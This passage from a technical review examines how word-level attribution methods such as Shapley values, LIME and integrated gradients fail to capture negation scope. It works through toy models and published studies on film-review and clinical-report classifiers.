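These complications disappear when words don't affect each other. If the toy model were p − n, all five methods would give +1 and −1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a general version of this for smooth models. They consider complete methods that give a score of zero to any input the model ignores, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. Every such method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further condition on the method, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder, and the remainder is zero for a linear model.

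In the toy model, adding a remainder of +1/2 to each word's gradient times input score (0 and −1) gives the Shapley values (+1/2 and −1/2). The remainder is as large in magnitude as the Shapley values. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual properties too restrictive because they push different methods towards the same answers. For negation, it probably matters more where the methods can still differ. Each word in the toy model has a linear effect by itself, so all the curvature comes from the way "no" changes the effect of "pneumonia".

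### Equal scores, different scopes

Now add a third input, e, for the word "effusion", and suppose a note reads "No pneumonia, effusion". In medical shorthand this could deny both findings or only the pneumonia. The output is now an alarm score rather than a probability, so it can go above 1 or below 0. Here are three models that a hospital might have:

- The wide-scope model is (p + e)(1 − n). Each finding adds a point, and "no" cancels both.
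- The narrow-scope model is 1.5p − 2np + 0.5e. "Pneumonia" adds 1.5 points by itself, but "no pneumonia" is mildly reassuring and subtracts half a point. "Effusion" adds half a point whether or not "no" is present.
- The additive model is 0.5p − n + 0.5e. "No" subtracts a point wherever it appears, so the model has no concept of scope.

All three models output 0 on the full note and have identical Shapley values. When a model contains a product of two words, the Shapley method splits that term equally between them. The wide-scope model expands to p + e − np − ne, so "pneumonia" gets 1 − 1/2 = +1/2, "effusion" gets the same, and "no" gets −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. In the narrow-scope model, the term −2np subtracts 1 from each of its two words. That leaves 1.5 − 1 = +1/2 for "pneumonia" and −1 for "no", while "effusion" stays at +1/2. The additive model's scores are its coefficients, which are the same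 three numbers. Integrated gradients and equal-weight LIME also produce these scores.

The models nevertheless disagree on most of the shorter texts:

| Words in the text | Wide scope | Narrow scope | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pneumonia | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| effusion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| no | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| pneumonia, effusion | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| no, pneumonia | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
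| no, effusion | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| no, pneumonia, effusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting "pneumonia" from the note leaves the output at 0 in the wide-scope model, raises it to 0.5 in the narrow-scope model and lowers it to −0.5 in the additive one. Yet "pneumonia" has a score of +1/2 in all three, so a reader can't even tell from the score whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same.

The narrow-scope model has a mirror image, 1.5e − 2ne + 0.5p, in which "no" applies to the effusion instead. It has the same three scores, so a doctor looking at the colours couldn't tell which of the two diseases the model had connected with "no". LIME's misfit would help a little if the program reported it, because it is zero for the additive model but not for the others. But the misfit is the same for the narrow-scope model and its mirror image, so it can show that some words interact but not which ones.

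Leave-one-out does separate the wide-scope and narrow-scope models. It gives "pneumonia", "no" and "effusion" scores of 0, −2 and 0 in the wide-scope model, and −0.5, −2 and +0.5 in the narrow-scope one. But it can't separate the wide-scope model, in which "no" cancels both findings, from the model 2p(1 − n), which ignores "effusion" and in which "no" cancels only the pneumonia. Both get scores of 0, −2 and 0. Shapley values can separate these two, since they give "effusion" a score of 0 only in the second. Using both methods would therefore catch more differences than using one, but a hospital would have to know to look for them.

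### More texts than scores

These coincidences occur because a text has more versions than it has words. Deleting some, all or none of the words in a text of d words gives 2^d versions. The three-word note has eight, which are the rows of the table above, and the ten-word X-ray line has 1,024. A display with one score per word has only ten numbers to describe the model's output on all 1,024.

Most methods based on removing words compute each score as a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) writes these weights, for d words, as a matrix with d rows and 2^d columns, so at least 2^d − d independent changes to the outputs leave every score the same. For the X-ray line, that is 1,014. Some of these changes are harmless, such as raising every output by the same amount, but others turn a wide scope into a narrow one. Using different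 weights changes which differences the scores miss, as the comparison of Shapley values and leave-one-out showed, but the scores will always miss some.

It's also possible to ask how wrong the best possible set of scores must be. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, define an "insertion error" for each subset of the inputs. It is the gap between the change in output when those inputs are added to an empty baseline and the sum of their scores. In the toy model, if "pneumonia" scores a and "no" scores b, the total insertion error is

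|1 − a| + |b| + |a + b|

The total error can't be less than 1, whatever a and b are. The Shapley values reach that minimum, while gradient times input has a total error of 3. By this measure, Shapley values summarize the toy model's outputs better, but no pair of scores can represent all of the model's behaviour.

You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for larger models made of two overlapping products. The bound they computed grew roughly exponentially with the number of inputs. The number of subsets in the total also doubles with every input, so the error per subset need not grow. They also prove that the error can drop to zero if a model may score suitable groups of inputs instead of single ones. In the toy model, +1 for "pneumonia" and −1 for the pair "no" and "pneumonia" reproduce all four outputs, which is the idea behind interaction scores.

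All of this shows that some models share scores, but it doesn't show that trained language models often do. A trained model might be close to additive around a particular text, and one score per word would then describe it well. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that current language models are additive in general. It proves that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all of them, cannot assign each word a fixed weight and add the weights up, except in trivial cases.

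The proof considers a text that repeats one word. An additive model's output must keep changing as the word repeats. A transformer combines words through attention, which takes a weighted average of them, and the average of identical things stays the same however many there are. The proof leaves out the information about word position that real transformers use. To check that this didn't matter, Leemann and colleagues trained ordinary versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial data that followed an additive rule. The models gave almost constant outputs as the word "perfect" repeated. Radiology reports don't repeat a single word like this, so the result is more about transformers in general than about any particular explanation.

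Their alternative uses two scores for each word, a value and an importance. The output is a weighted average of the values, and words with higher importance get more weight. This can imitate a simple negation. If "pneumonia" has a value of 1, and "no" has a value of 0 and a much higher importance, then "pneumonia" alone produces 1, while "no pneumonia" produces nearly 0. In tests that deleted up to ten random words from a text, the two-score model predicted the outputs with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor. But in tests that deleted the most important words first from film reviews, ordinary Shapley values did equally well on average, so one score per word may be enough to rank words.

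Two numbers still don't capture scope. An average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so if "not" and "bad" are both negative by themselves, the method cannot make "not bad" positive. The formula also ignores word order, so it would give the same output for the X-ray line if "pneumonia" and "effusion" were swapped.

### The impossibility theorem

The scope examples rely on words that interact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies even without interactions. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. *Linear* here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

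Suppose a user wants to know how the model would respond if one input changed somewhat, and has two possibilities in mind. Perhaps the output would rise as the input increases, or perhaps it would fall. The user looks at the scores and picks one. As with NegEx, one can describe the user's success by sensitivity and specificity, except that each now refers to the worst case among all the models that fit one of the possibilities. The theorem states that, for any rule the user might follow,

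sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin already achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the scores alone can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

The case of a single input shows why. Completeness forces the input's score to equal f(x) − f(baseline), which depends on the model's output at just two points. Suppose one model's output is rising at x and another's is falling. Changing the models' outputs near the baseline, far from x, can make their scores equal without affecting their behavior near x. Linearity extends this argument to any number of inputs, since a model can be a sum of one-input functions and only one of them needs to change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such pairs of models.

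The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary over a range around its current value, and the baseline must include points outside that range. Bilodeau and colleagues say that an input with discrete values would also work if it had more than a few of them. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include the bent ones, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

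The theorem therefore doesn't cover a word that is simply present or absent, because such an input has no range. It does apply to the numbers that integrated gradients works on, which encode a word inside a language model. For deletions, the three models of "No pneumonia, effusion" show a similar limit without the theorem. Deleting "pneumonia" could raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, all with the same score of +1/2.

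It also leaves several things possible:

- If the model is known to be linear, the scores describe it correctly.
- For very small changes to an input, the plain gradient is reliable, although complete and linear methods may not be.
- The user may know something about the data or the training that excludes the bent models.
- The user can run the model again on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs could reveal whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. Finding out what happens when someone deletes one "no" takes a single extra run.

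A worst-case theorem may matter little if the bad cases are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of very simple one-input models with a random coefficient. For a range of baselines, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. None of the experiments used text, so they don't show how often the problem arises with words.

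The theorem is about what a user can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear, and such methods do exist. Other works sometimes describe it too broadly, as when Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on rankings of correlated inputs, and its core proof has been checked with Lean, a proof-checking program.

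### Can better specification rescue word scores?

Sarpong and Commey defend attribution against most of these criticisms. In their view, a method fails when researchers use it to answer a question it was not designed for. Once researchers have chosen a baseline and a way of representing a missing word, the scores are exact answers to a narrow question. A disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if researchers made the same choices for both. A result that depends on the baseline is a problem only when researchers don't state their baseline or present the result as the one true explanation. They therefore propose a checklist of ten items that every study should report.

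The defence works well for the five methods on the toy model. "Pneumonia" scores 0 if the score measures the effect of deleting it from "no pneumonia", and +1/2 if the score measures its average contribution as the text builds up from nothing. A reader who knows what each score measures will see no contradiction. The defence also fits the impossibility theorem fairly well, since Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their task precisely and then choose a method for it.

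The checklist is much less help with scope. In the example of "No pneumonia, effusion", the method, the baseline and the text were the same for every model, and so were the scores. With more detail about the baseline, a reader still couldn't tell whether "no" cancels the pneumonia, the effusion or both. Sarpong and Commey acknowledge that scores for single tokens (words or pieces of words) don't capture compositional structure, and they point to methods that score interactions. But interactions between words are missing from their table of failure modes, which researchers are supposed to consult when they use the checklist. A study could therefore complete all ten items without warning readers about scope.

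Although word scores aren't wrong to leave out scope, it is what a doctor would most want to know about a highlighted "no". The omission is acceptable for an analyst who has a narrow question and remembers it while reading the scores, but not for a display that shows coloured words to people who were never told the question.

*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* says that a positive Shapley value means the token's presence increased the log probability of the output, compared with the baseline. This can mislead readers. In the narrow-scope model, "pneumonia" has a score of +1/2, but its presence in the full note lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. The statement is defensible if readers remember that the method averages over many combinations of words, which the blog post does explain, but few people will remember this when they look at a red word.

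The checklist asks researchers to state what counts as an input, so an analyst could treat "no pneumonia" as a single unit and give it one score instead of dividing the credit between its words. But to group the words correctly, the analyst would already need to know which finding the model had connected with "no".

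## What word scores show when real models read negation

A trained model could behave like any of the toy models above, and its developers usually don't know which. Researchers have computed word scores for real models that read negation, first on film reviews and later on medical text. Most checked whether the negation cue gets a high score, which is easier than checking whether the model connects the cue with the right words.

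### Film reviews

The most thorough early study examined the LSTM, a neural network that was standard for text before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Its *gates* are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the signals inside the network, so a gate near 0 blocks a signal and a gate near 1 lets it through.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, explained LSTMs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output for one class and passes that number backwards, layer by layer, to the words. Where a unit adds up its inputs, each input gets a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If inputs of 3 and 1 add up to 4, and the unit has a relevance of 8, the inputs get 6 and 2.

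At a gate, the network multiplies a signal by a gate value, so there is no obvious way to divide the relevance between them. The rule that worked best gives all of it to the signal and none to the gate. This rule comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017). They argue that the gate has already had its effect, because it controlled how much of the signal got through and therefore how much relevance comes back.

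That rule can produce scores that add up correctly but don't show the negation. The toy model p(1 − n) is a gate, in which "no" blocks the signal from "pneumonia". For the text "no pneumonia", the rule gives "no" a score of 0 because it acts only through the gate. "Pneumonia" also scores 0 because the output is 0, which leaves nothing to pass back. In a real LSTM, each word also feeds the signal, so a negation cue can still get a score that way, but the rule doesn't count anything the cue does purely by closing a gate.

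Arras and colleagues first tried the rule on arithmetic, where they knew the right answer. They trained tiny LSTMs to add or subtract the only two numbers that mattered in a sequence. A faithful explanation should give all the relevance to those two numbers. For subtraction, the first number's score should rise with its value (a correlation of 1), and the second number's score should fall as its value rises (−1).

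| Method | Addition: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation for first number | Subtraction: correlation for second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | over 99% | 98% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Leave-one-out (occlusion) | over 99% | 25% | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | over 99% | 49% | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Relevance propagation, gate gets nothing | over 99% | 99% | 0.99 | −0.99 |
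| Relevance propagation, gate gets half | 54% | 42% | 0.08 | −0.29 |

Leave-one-out and contextual decomposition, which can score phrases as well as words, did well on addition and badly on subtraction. Order matters in subtraction but not in addition, and it also matters to the meaning of most sentences with a "no" in them. Arras and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out failed because the networks were always trained on two relevant numbers and didn't work properly when one was removed. Even subtraction is easier than negation, though, because neither number changes the effect of the other. Arras and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary for a method to be trustworthy, but not sufficient.

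They then tested negation in an LSTM that rates film reviews from very negative to very positive. They paired eight negation words with 50 positive words, and the network rated 60% of the pairs negative, 26% neutral and 14% positive. They kept the five negation words that worked most reliably, and only the 213 pairs that the network had rated negative. In these pairs, the negation word scored +2.5 towards "negative" on average, and the positive word scored −1.4.

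As one would hope, the cue counts toward the negative rating and the positive word counts against it. But these scores cover only the cases in which the network got the negation right. Arras and colleagues excluded the failures so that they would not mistake an error by the model for an error by the method. Their display uses "not" to stand for similar words, but the five cues they kept were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor".

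Arras and colleagues also negated negative words, as in "never bad". The network rated 99% of those pairs negative or very negative, and they were left out of the averages. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) found the same asymmetry in two other small models, one of them a single-layer transformer. Removing the first word from 65 phrases that began with "not", "never" or "hardly" raised the score every time, even though 48 of the phrases were negative. These models came close to the additive toy model, so one score per word describes them well and the fault is in how they process negation.

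The evidence is mixed. In the 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues examined scores for the "very negative" rating in whole sentences from the same film-review network. "Not" and "n't" counted in favour of that rating before words like "funny" and "worth", but against it before "horrible" and "waste". Perhaps the network registered the negation of a negative word, but too weakly to change its rating. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, saw a similar change of sign when they used LIME on another LSTM. "Not" had a positive score in a sentence with "not bad" and a negative one in a sentence with "not very good". Each score was accurate for its own sentence, but a reader who had seen only the first might well expect "not" to have a positive score in other sentences.

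Scores can still help diagnose an error if someone follows them up with further tests. The film-review network rated "it never fails to engage us" as negative, with a strong score on "fails" and little sign that "never" mattered. Arras and colleagues then ran shorter versions. The network rated "engages us" positive and "never engages us" negative, so it could respond to "never", but apparently not when "fails" followed. The extra runs make this explanation convincing, because the scores alone could also have come from a fault in the scoring method.

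### Does a higher score on "no" mean better understanding?

In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) report that training on negation raised the score of "no", as one might expect if the model had been ignoring the word. They tested CheXagent, a Stanford model that matches chest X-rays with text, on 99 prompts about pleural effusion. For each prompt, the model had to pick the ten best matches from 70 X-rays, half of which showed an effusion. Before this training, the model often returned X-rays with an effusion when the prompt said there was none.

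Vu and Sheshappanavar fine-tuned two versions of the model's text encoder. They trained both to match each X-ray with its own description rather than with the others in its batch. They also trained the second version on opposing pairs, such as an X-ray and prompt with an effusion alongside an X-ray and prompt without one. They then used gradients to measure how much the negation token contributed to the match between text and image.

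| Model | Relative attribution to the negation token | Retrieval on negated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original CheXagent | 0.107 | – |
| Fine-tuned on matching pairs | 0.112 | about 10% better |
| Fine-tuned on opposites | 0.127 | nearly 15% better |

Vu and Sheshappanavar conclude that training with opposites makes the model treat negation as meaningful. The retrieval results support this to some extent, since they measure what the model does. The attribution scores add very little because they seem to come from a single prompt, the differences are 0.005 and 0.020, and there are no error bars. Even if the scores were unrelated to retrieval, three models would rank in the same order on both measures one time in six.

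A score of 0.107 may not be low. If these figures are shares of the total, an equal split over a nine-token prompt would give each token 0.111. It would help to see the scores of other words in the prompt, the same scores on a few dozen more prompts, and a repeat of the fine-tuning from a different random start. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the increase is a side effect of any further training.

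Even a better experiment would not settle what a higher score means. Gradients shrink when a model is certain, so a model that handled "no" perfectly could give it a lower score than a less certain model would. The score could also be high for the wrong reason. Every prompt in the study concerned the same disease, so a model that took any "no" to mean "healthy", whatever its scope, could do well on retrieval and rely heavily on the cue.

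The score also depends on the task. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) examined language models on words negated by a prefix or suffix, like "afebrile". When the models judged sentiment, integrated gradients gave high scores to the negative prefixes and suffixes. The paper reports no clear pattern in the scores when the models had to say whether a word contained a negation, even though the prefix or suffix determines the answer.

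Radiology reports offer a better-documented case. In *Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports*, Courtman, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a medical version of BERT on reports of brain MRI scans and explained it with SHAP, a widely used toolkit for estimating Shapley values. The models were accurate, and "No" was among the most informative words for both "normal" and "no small vessel disease". Courtman and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are sensitive to negation. It shows that "No" affects the output, but normal reports presumably contain many denials, so a model that merely counted them would also rank "No" highly.

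One error suggests this. All five versions of the model classified an abnormal report as normal, and Courtman and colleagues say the model "seemingly" applied the "No" in the first sentence to the second sentence as well. If so, this is a scope error in a clinical model, and NegEx, which handles each sentence separately, would have avoided it. But the word scores can't distinguish that explanation from a simpler one, in which the model counts "No" as a sign of health without connecting it to any other words. Courtman and colleagues recommend phrase-level scores for future work. Running the model on the second sentence alone would also help. If the model then classified it as abnormal, the first sentence must have caused the error, and deleting only the "No" would show whether that word was responsible.

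### When "no" gets a high score and the analyst removes it

Sometimes a method does highlight the negation cue, but people discard it. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 467 discharge summaries of kidney stone patients to predict whether a stay would be longer than the median. They ran LIME on 20 summaries and collected the ten highest-scoring words from each. "No" was among the most frequent words collected, along with "and", "Your", numbers and underscores.

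Miok and colleagues treat all of these as uninformative. They filtered out the symbols and the *stopwords*, common words that text-processing programs often discard. Words like "pain", "blood" and "ureteral" top the filtered chart, which they consider a more plausible account of the model's reasoning. But "pain" in a discharge summary could come from "severe pain" or from "no pain", and the filter removes the word that distinguishes them. Filtering makes the chart more plausible but no more faithful, since nobody had checked whether the model relied on "no".

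They do warn that filtering can discard words that matter only in context, and they suggest detecting medical phrases before removing stopwords. They may also be right that some of the high scores reflect how often a word occurs rather than what it means. But they should have tested "no" before removing it, for instance by deleting it from a few summaries and checking whether the prediction changed. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, a study of reports about patient safety, also dismisses a negation word. LIME put "not" among the most influential words, and the study lists it with "was" and "till" as evidence that the classifier relied on irrelevant words.

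Miok and colleagues also show what LIME's altered texts look like. They wrote a short note about a patient with chest pain and had LIME produce 500 versions with random words missing. The model gave "long stay" a probability above 75% for 86 of them. One of these begins "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease" and still got 77.8%. They consider it a fundamental flaw that LIME builds its explanation from text no doctor would write.

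The number is hard to interpret because they don't give the model's prediction for the intact note. If that was also high, a high prediction might be reasonable for a broken version that still mentions diabetes and nitroglycerin. The note also contains no negation. It does contain the cue "history of", but this is missing from the quoted version, so an old diagnosis becomes a bare mention of a disease. Random deletion also removes "no", so some of LIME's altered versions of a report will assert a disease that the original denied.

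### How deletion tests treat a cue

Tests of faithfulness also rely on deleting words. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring words should change the model's output, and keeping only those words should leave it the same.

Negation cues are unusual in such tests because removing one can reverse the meaning without breaking the grammar. Removing "No" from the X-ray line leaves "Evidence of pneumonia, but effusion persists". If the output changes, the model has probably responded to the new meaning. Removing "pneumonia" leaves "No evidence of, but effusion persists". If the output changes then, the model might have responded to the missing disease or to the broken grammar.

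In the toy model, the result also depends on which word the tester removes first. If the tester removes "no" from "no pneumonia" and then "pneumonia", the output goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 throughout. An explanation that ranks "no" first therefore looks faithful, and one that ranks "pneumonia" first looks useless, although the output depends on the two words together. Keeping only the highest-scoring word is even less informative when that word is "no", because the output is 0 both for "no" alone and for an empty text.

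Real reports also repeat information. *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal* tested the five words that SHAP or LIME scored highest in clinical reports. A classifier given only those five words was about as accurate as one given the whole report, but so was a classifier given everything except those words. Similarly, if a report contains both "lungs clear" and "no pneumonia", deleting "no" might barely change the output even if the model had used it.

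Two explanation methods can do about equally well on a deletion test and still score the same words differently. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, compared SHAP and integrated gradients on a model that judges whether medical studies used rigorous methods. On a deletion test where higher is better, SHAP got 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225, but the correlation between their word scores was only 0.37. They also asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to mask words, watch the classifier's output and write its own scores. Those scores got at most 0.029 on the test and barely correlated with the other two sets.

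The test can also favour methods that resemble it. When Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from film reviews, leave-one-out did best, as they had expected.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

One way to avoid fragments is to have a second model rewrite the highlighted words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, fine-tuned language models as editors. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and the editor fills the gaps to try to change the classifier's answer. If that fails, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. By this measure, an attribution method is more faithful if the editor needs to change fewer words.

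Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked how natural the edited texts were by measuring the probability that the classifier, Google's small Gemma model, assigned to them. They counted a text as abnormal if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. For the version of Gemma not fine-tuned on the task, erasing words made 20% to 81% of short film reviews abnormal, depending on the attribution method. Replacing words with a mask token made over 90% abnormal, while using the editors made at most 11% abnormal. For the fine-tuned version, hardly any text counted as abnormal however they altered it.

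Under this test, an editor can change "not good" to "very good" by replacing the cue, or to "not bad" by replacing the adjective. Both edits are fluent and reverse the meaning, so a model that understands negation should change its answer either way. The test can therefore treat the two words as equally important, as Shapley values do, whereas the deletion test favoured "no" in the toy model. Whether an explanation of a negated phrase looks faithful can thus depend on the choice of test.

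On the fine-tuned Gemma, gradient size was the best method for short film reviews. With it, the editors had to mask about 34% of the tokens, compared with 45% for words chosen at random. Integrated gradients and a Shapley-based method did no better than random, though Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed integrated gradients with only five steps along the path, which may have hurt its results. Gradient size has no sign, so it can show where a small edit would change the answer but not whether "no" raised or lowered the output. On the other version of Gemma, all the methods were closer to random, and for classifying news stories none consistently beat it.

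*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a different problem with deletion tests. Some recent tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so they keep more of the text for methods that give higher scores overall. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while several standard methods kept around 20. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words, then retested the methods on versions of Llama and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters.

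The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average when the test removed important words, but no method clearly won when the test kept them. On short film reviews, when the test removed important words, random scores beat every method on one of the two models and came within 0.003 of the best on the other. This makes it hard to trust the score a method gives to "not" in a short sentence.

Huang and Chan illustrate their method, Grad-ELLM, with a negative review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM highlights the whole phrase, whereas other methods tend to highlight "positive" or words near it. Grad-ELLM's explanation is more plausible, because a reader would be puzzled to see only "positive" highlighted in a negative review. However, Huang and Chan don't report what happens when "very little" is removed. The review is long, and the model might well have called it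 negative without those two words. The display also marks only the top tenth of tokens and doesn't show the direction of their effect, so it doesn't show that "very little" reversed the effect of "positive".

### A hidden message in a long text

Most of these tests used short texts, while a patient's notes can run to many pages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution on long prompts by hiding a message in irrelevant text. The message gave a password for an invented place, and the prompt ended by asking for it. When the model answered correctly, they measured how much of the total score fell on the instructions, the message and the question, and counted any score on the irrelevant text as an error.

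The table gives the share that fell on the relevant parts for one of their three models, a seven-billion-parameter version of Mistral.

| Method | 1,000-token prompt | 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2, the best existing method | 20.4% | 5.6% |
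| ABO, the new method | 45.3% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method placed over 90% of its score on irrelevant text. ABO, which finds how much extra attention to each token would make the answer more likely, still placed about 85% of its score there.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but AT2 got better at picking out the relevant tokens relative to their share of the prompt. Those tokens make up 7.2% of the shorter prompt and only 0.7% of the longer one (first row of the table). AT2 gave them about three times their equal share at 1,000 tokens and about eight times at 10,000. The total score on irrelevant text grew because there was much more of it, with a little score on each word.

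In a separate experiment that supports this reading, Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked questions about what remained. With only the top 10% of tokens according to AT2, a recent Qwen model answered 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 3.6% for the method that scores every token equally. So the highest-ranked words in a long note may be worth reading, even when most of the colour on the page is noise. However, adding up the colour in each section could wrongly suggest that the model relied mainly on the longest one.

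Zhang and colleagues noticed that the noise is concentrated on common words like "the", "is" and "of", on punctuation and at the ends of sentences. They don't discuss "no", but it is also short and common, and a discharge summary can contain it dozens of times. A high score on "no" might therefore reflect this noise rather than the model's use of negation. Comparing it with the scores of nearby words like "the" would be a reasonable first check.

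Looking up a password is much simpler than reading a denial, and the models tested were fairly small. A test closer to medical use would hide "The patient denies chest pain" in a long note and ask whether the patient has chest pain. Both "denies" and "chest pain" should score highly.

### Which studies tested scope?

None of these studies used word scores to test scope. Arras and colleagues averaged scores only for a cue and the word or two after it, and such short phrases leave little doubt about what the cue applies to. Vu and Sheshappanavar looked only at the cue, in prompts about one disease, and Miok and colleagues counted how often "no" ranked near the top. Huang and Chan's example concerns one phrase. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, Zhou and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues did not single out negation. Courtman and colleagues suspected a scope error in one report but didn't test for it.

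Researchers have tested scope with attention weights, which measure how strongly a transformer links one word to another. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study that checked whether the words inside a cue's scope attend to the cue in BERT. In several parts of the network they did, even before any training on negation, and their attention predicted the scope better than assuming a fixed distance from the cue. Attention weights belong to pairs of words, so they can represent scope, which one score per word can't. But a link between two words doesn't show that the model used it to reach its answer.

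Word scores could still reveal some scope errors if the model gave a separate probability for each finding. For the X-ray line, "No" should have a strong negative score for pneumonia and a score near zero for effusion. A strong negative score for both would suggest that the model had negated the effusion too, or that it lowers every probability whenever "No" appears. Swapping the two findings in the text should swap the scores. A score near zero would still need checking with a minimal pair, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

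## Scores for phrases and pairs of words

When each word gets its own score, a highlighted "no" doesn't show which finding the model connected it with. Some methods therefore give one score to a whole phrase. Others compute an *interaction score* for two or more words, which is their joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced a way to score phrases in LSTMs. After each word, an LSTM updates a memory and computes a state from it. Both are lists of numbers, and the final state determines the output. Contextual decomposition follows a chosen phrase through the network and splits every state h into two parts:

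h = β + γ

β is the phrase's own contribution, and γ is everything that involves any other word. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Before the first word, β and γ are both zero.
2. At each word, the network computes its gates. It adds up contributions from the current word, the previous state and a constant, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. The method has to divide the result among the contributions. It adds them one at a time in every order and averages the changes, as Shapley values do for words. There are at most four contributions, so this is quick.
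3. The network then multiplies the gates by other signals to update its memory. The method multiplies out these sums. A product goes to β if it comes only from the phrase, or from the phrase and a constant. If any other word is involved, it goes to γ.
4. To get the new state, the network passes the memory through another S-shaped curve. The method divides the result between the phrase's part and the rest by the same kind of averaging as in step 2, then moves on to the next word.
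5. After the last word, it multiplies β by the network's output weights. The result is the phrase's score.

Suppose a gate has a value of 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the phrase, and it multiplies a signal of 3, of which 1 comes from the phrase. The product is 1.5, of which 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 goes to β and the other 1.3 goes to γ. A cue that acts through a gate can therefore get credit, unlike under the relevance propagation rule that gives gates nothing. Other words can still influence β a little, because Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate undivided, and that gate depends on every word so far. They found that dividing it did not improve the results.

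To measure negation, they subtract the scores of the parts from the score of the whole:

negation effect = score of the phrase − score of the cue − score of the negated words

In the toy model p(1 − n), if each score is the model's output for only the words being scored, the negation effect in "no pneumonia" is 0 − 0 − 1 = −1.

Murdoch and colleagues tested this on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87.2% accuracy. They searched the training data for short phrases with a negation word near the start, followed by words with a clear sentiment. Some of these negations were positive, like "isn't a bad film", and others negative, like "isn't very interesting". With contextual decomposition, the effects of the two groups were clearly separate and lay towards the extremes of the range for short phrases in general. With leave-one-out, the groups overlapped around zero,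 so the method would miss many negations.

The subtraction also means something different for leave-one-out, which scores a phrase by deleting it from the finished text. In the toy model, deleting both words gives a score of 0, deleting "no" gives −1 and deleting "pneumonia" gives 0. The negation effect is then 0 − (−1) − 0 = +1, the opposite sign. Anyone who uses leave-one-out to tell positive negations from negative ones therefore has to flip the sign, though this wouldn't remove the overlap.

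The test provides good evidence that the network learned some form of negation, but little evidence about scope. The data set came with a grammatical analysis of each sentence, so the researchers knew in advance which words each cue negated. Human labels also determined which negations counted as positive, so this is partly a test of plausibility. The list of eleven cues includes "remotely" and "lacks" but not "no", which accounts for about half of all negations in clinical reports.

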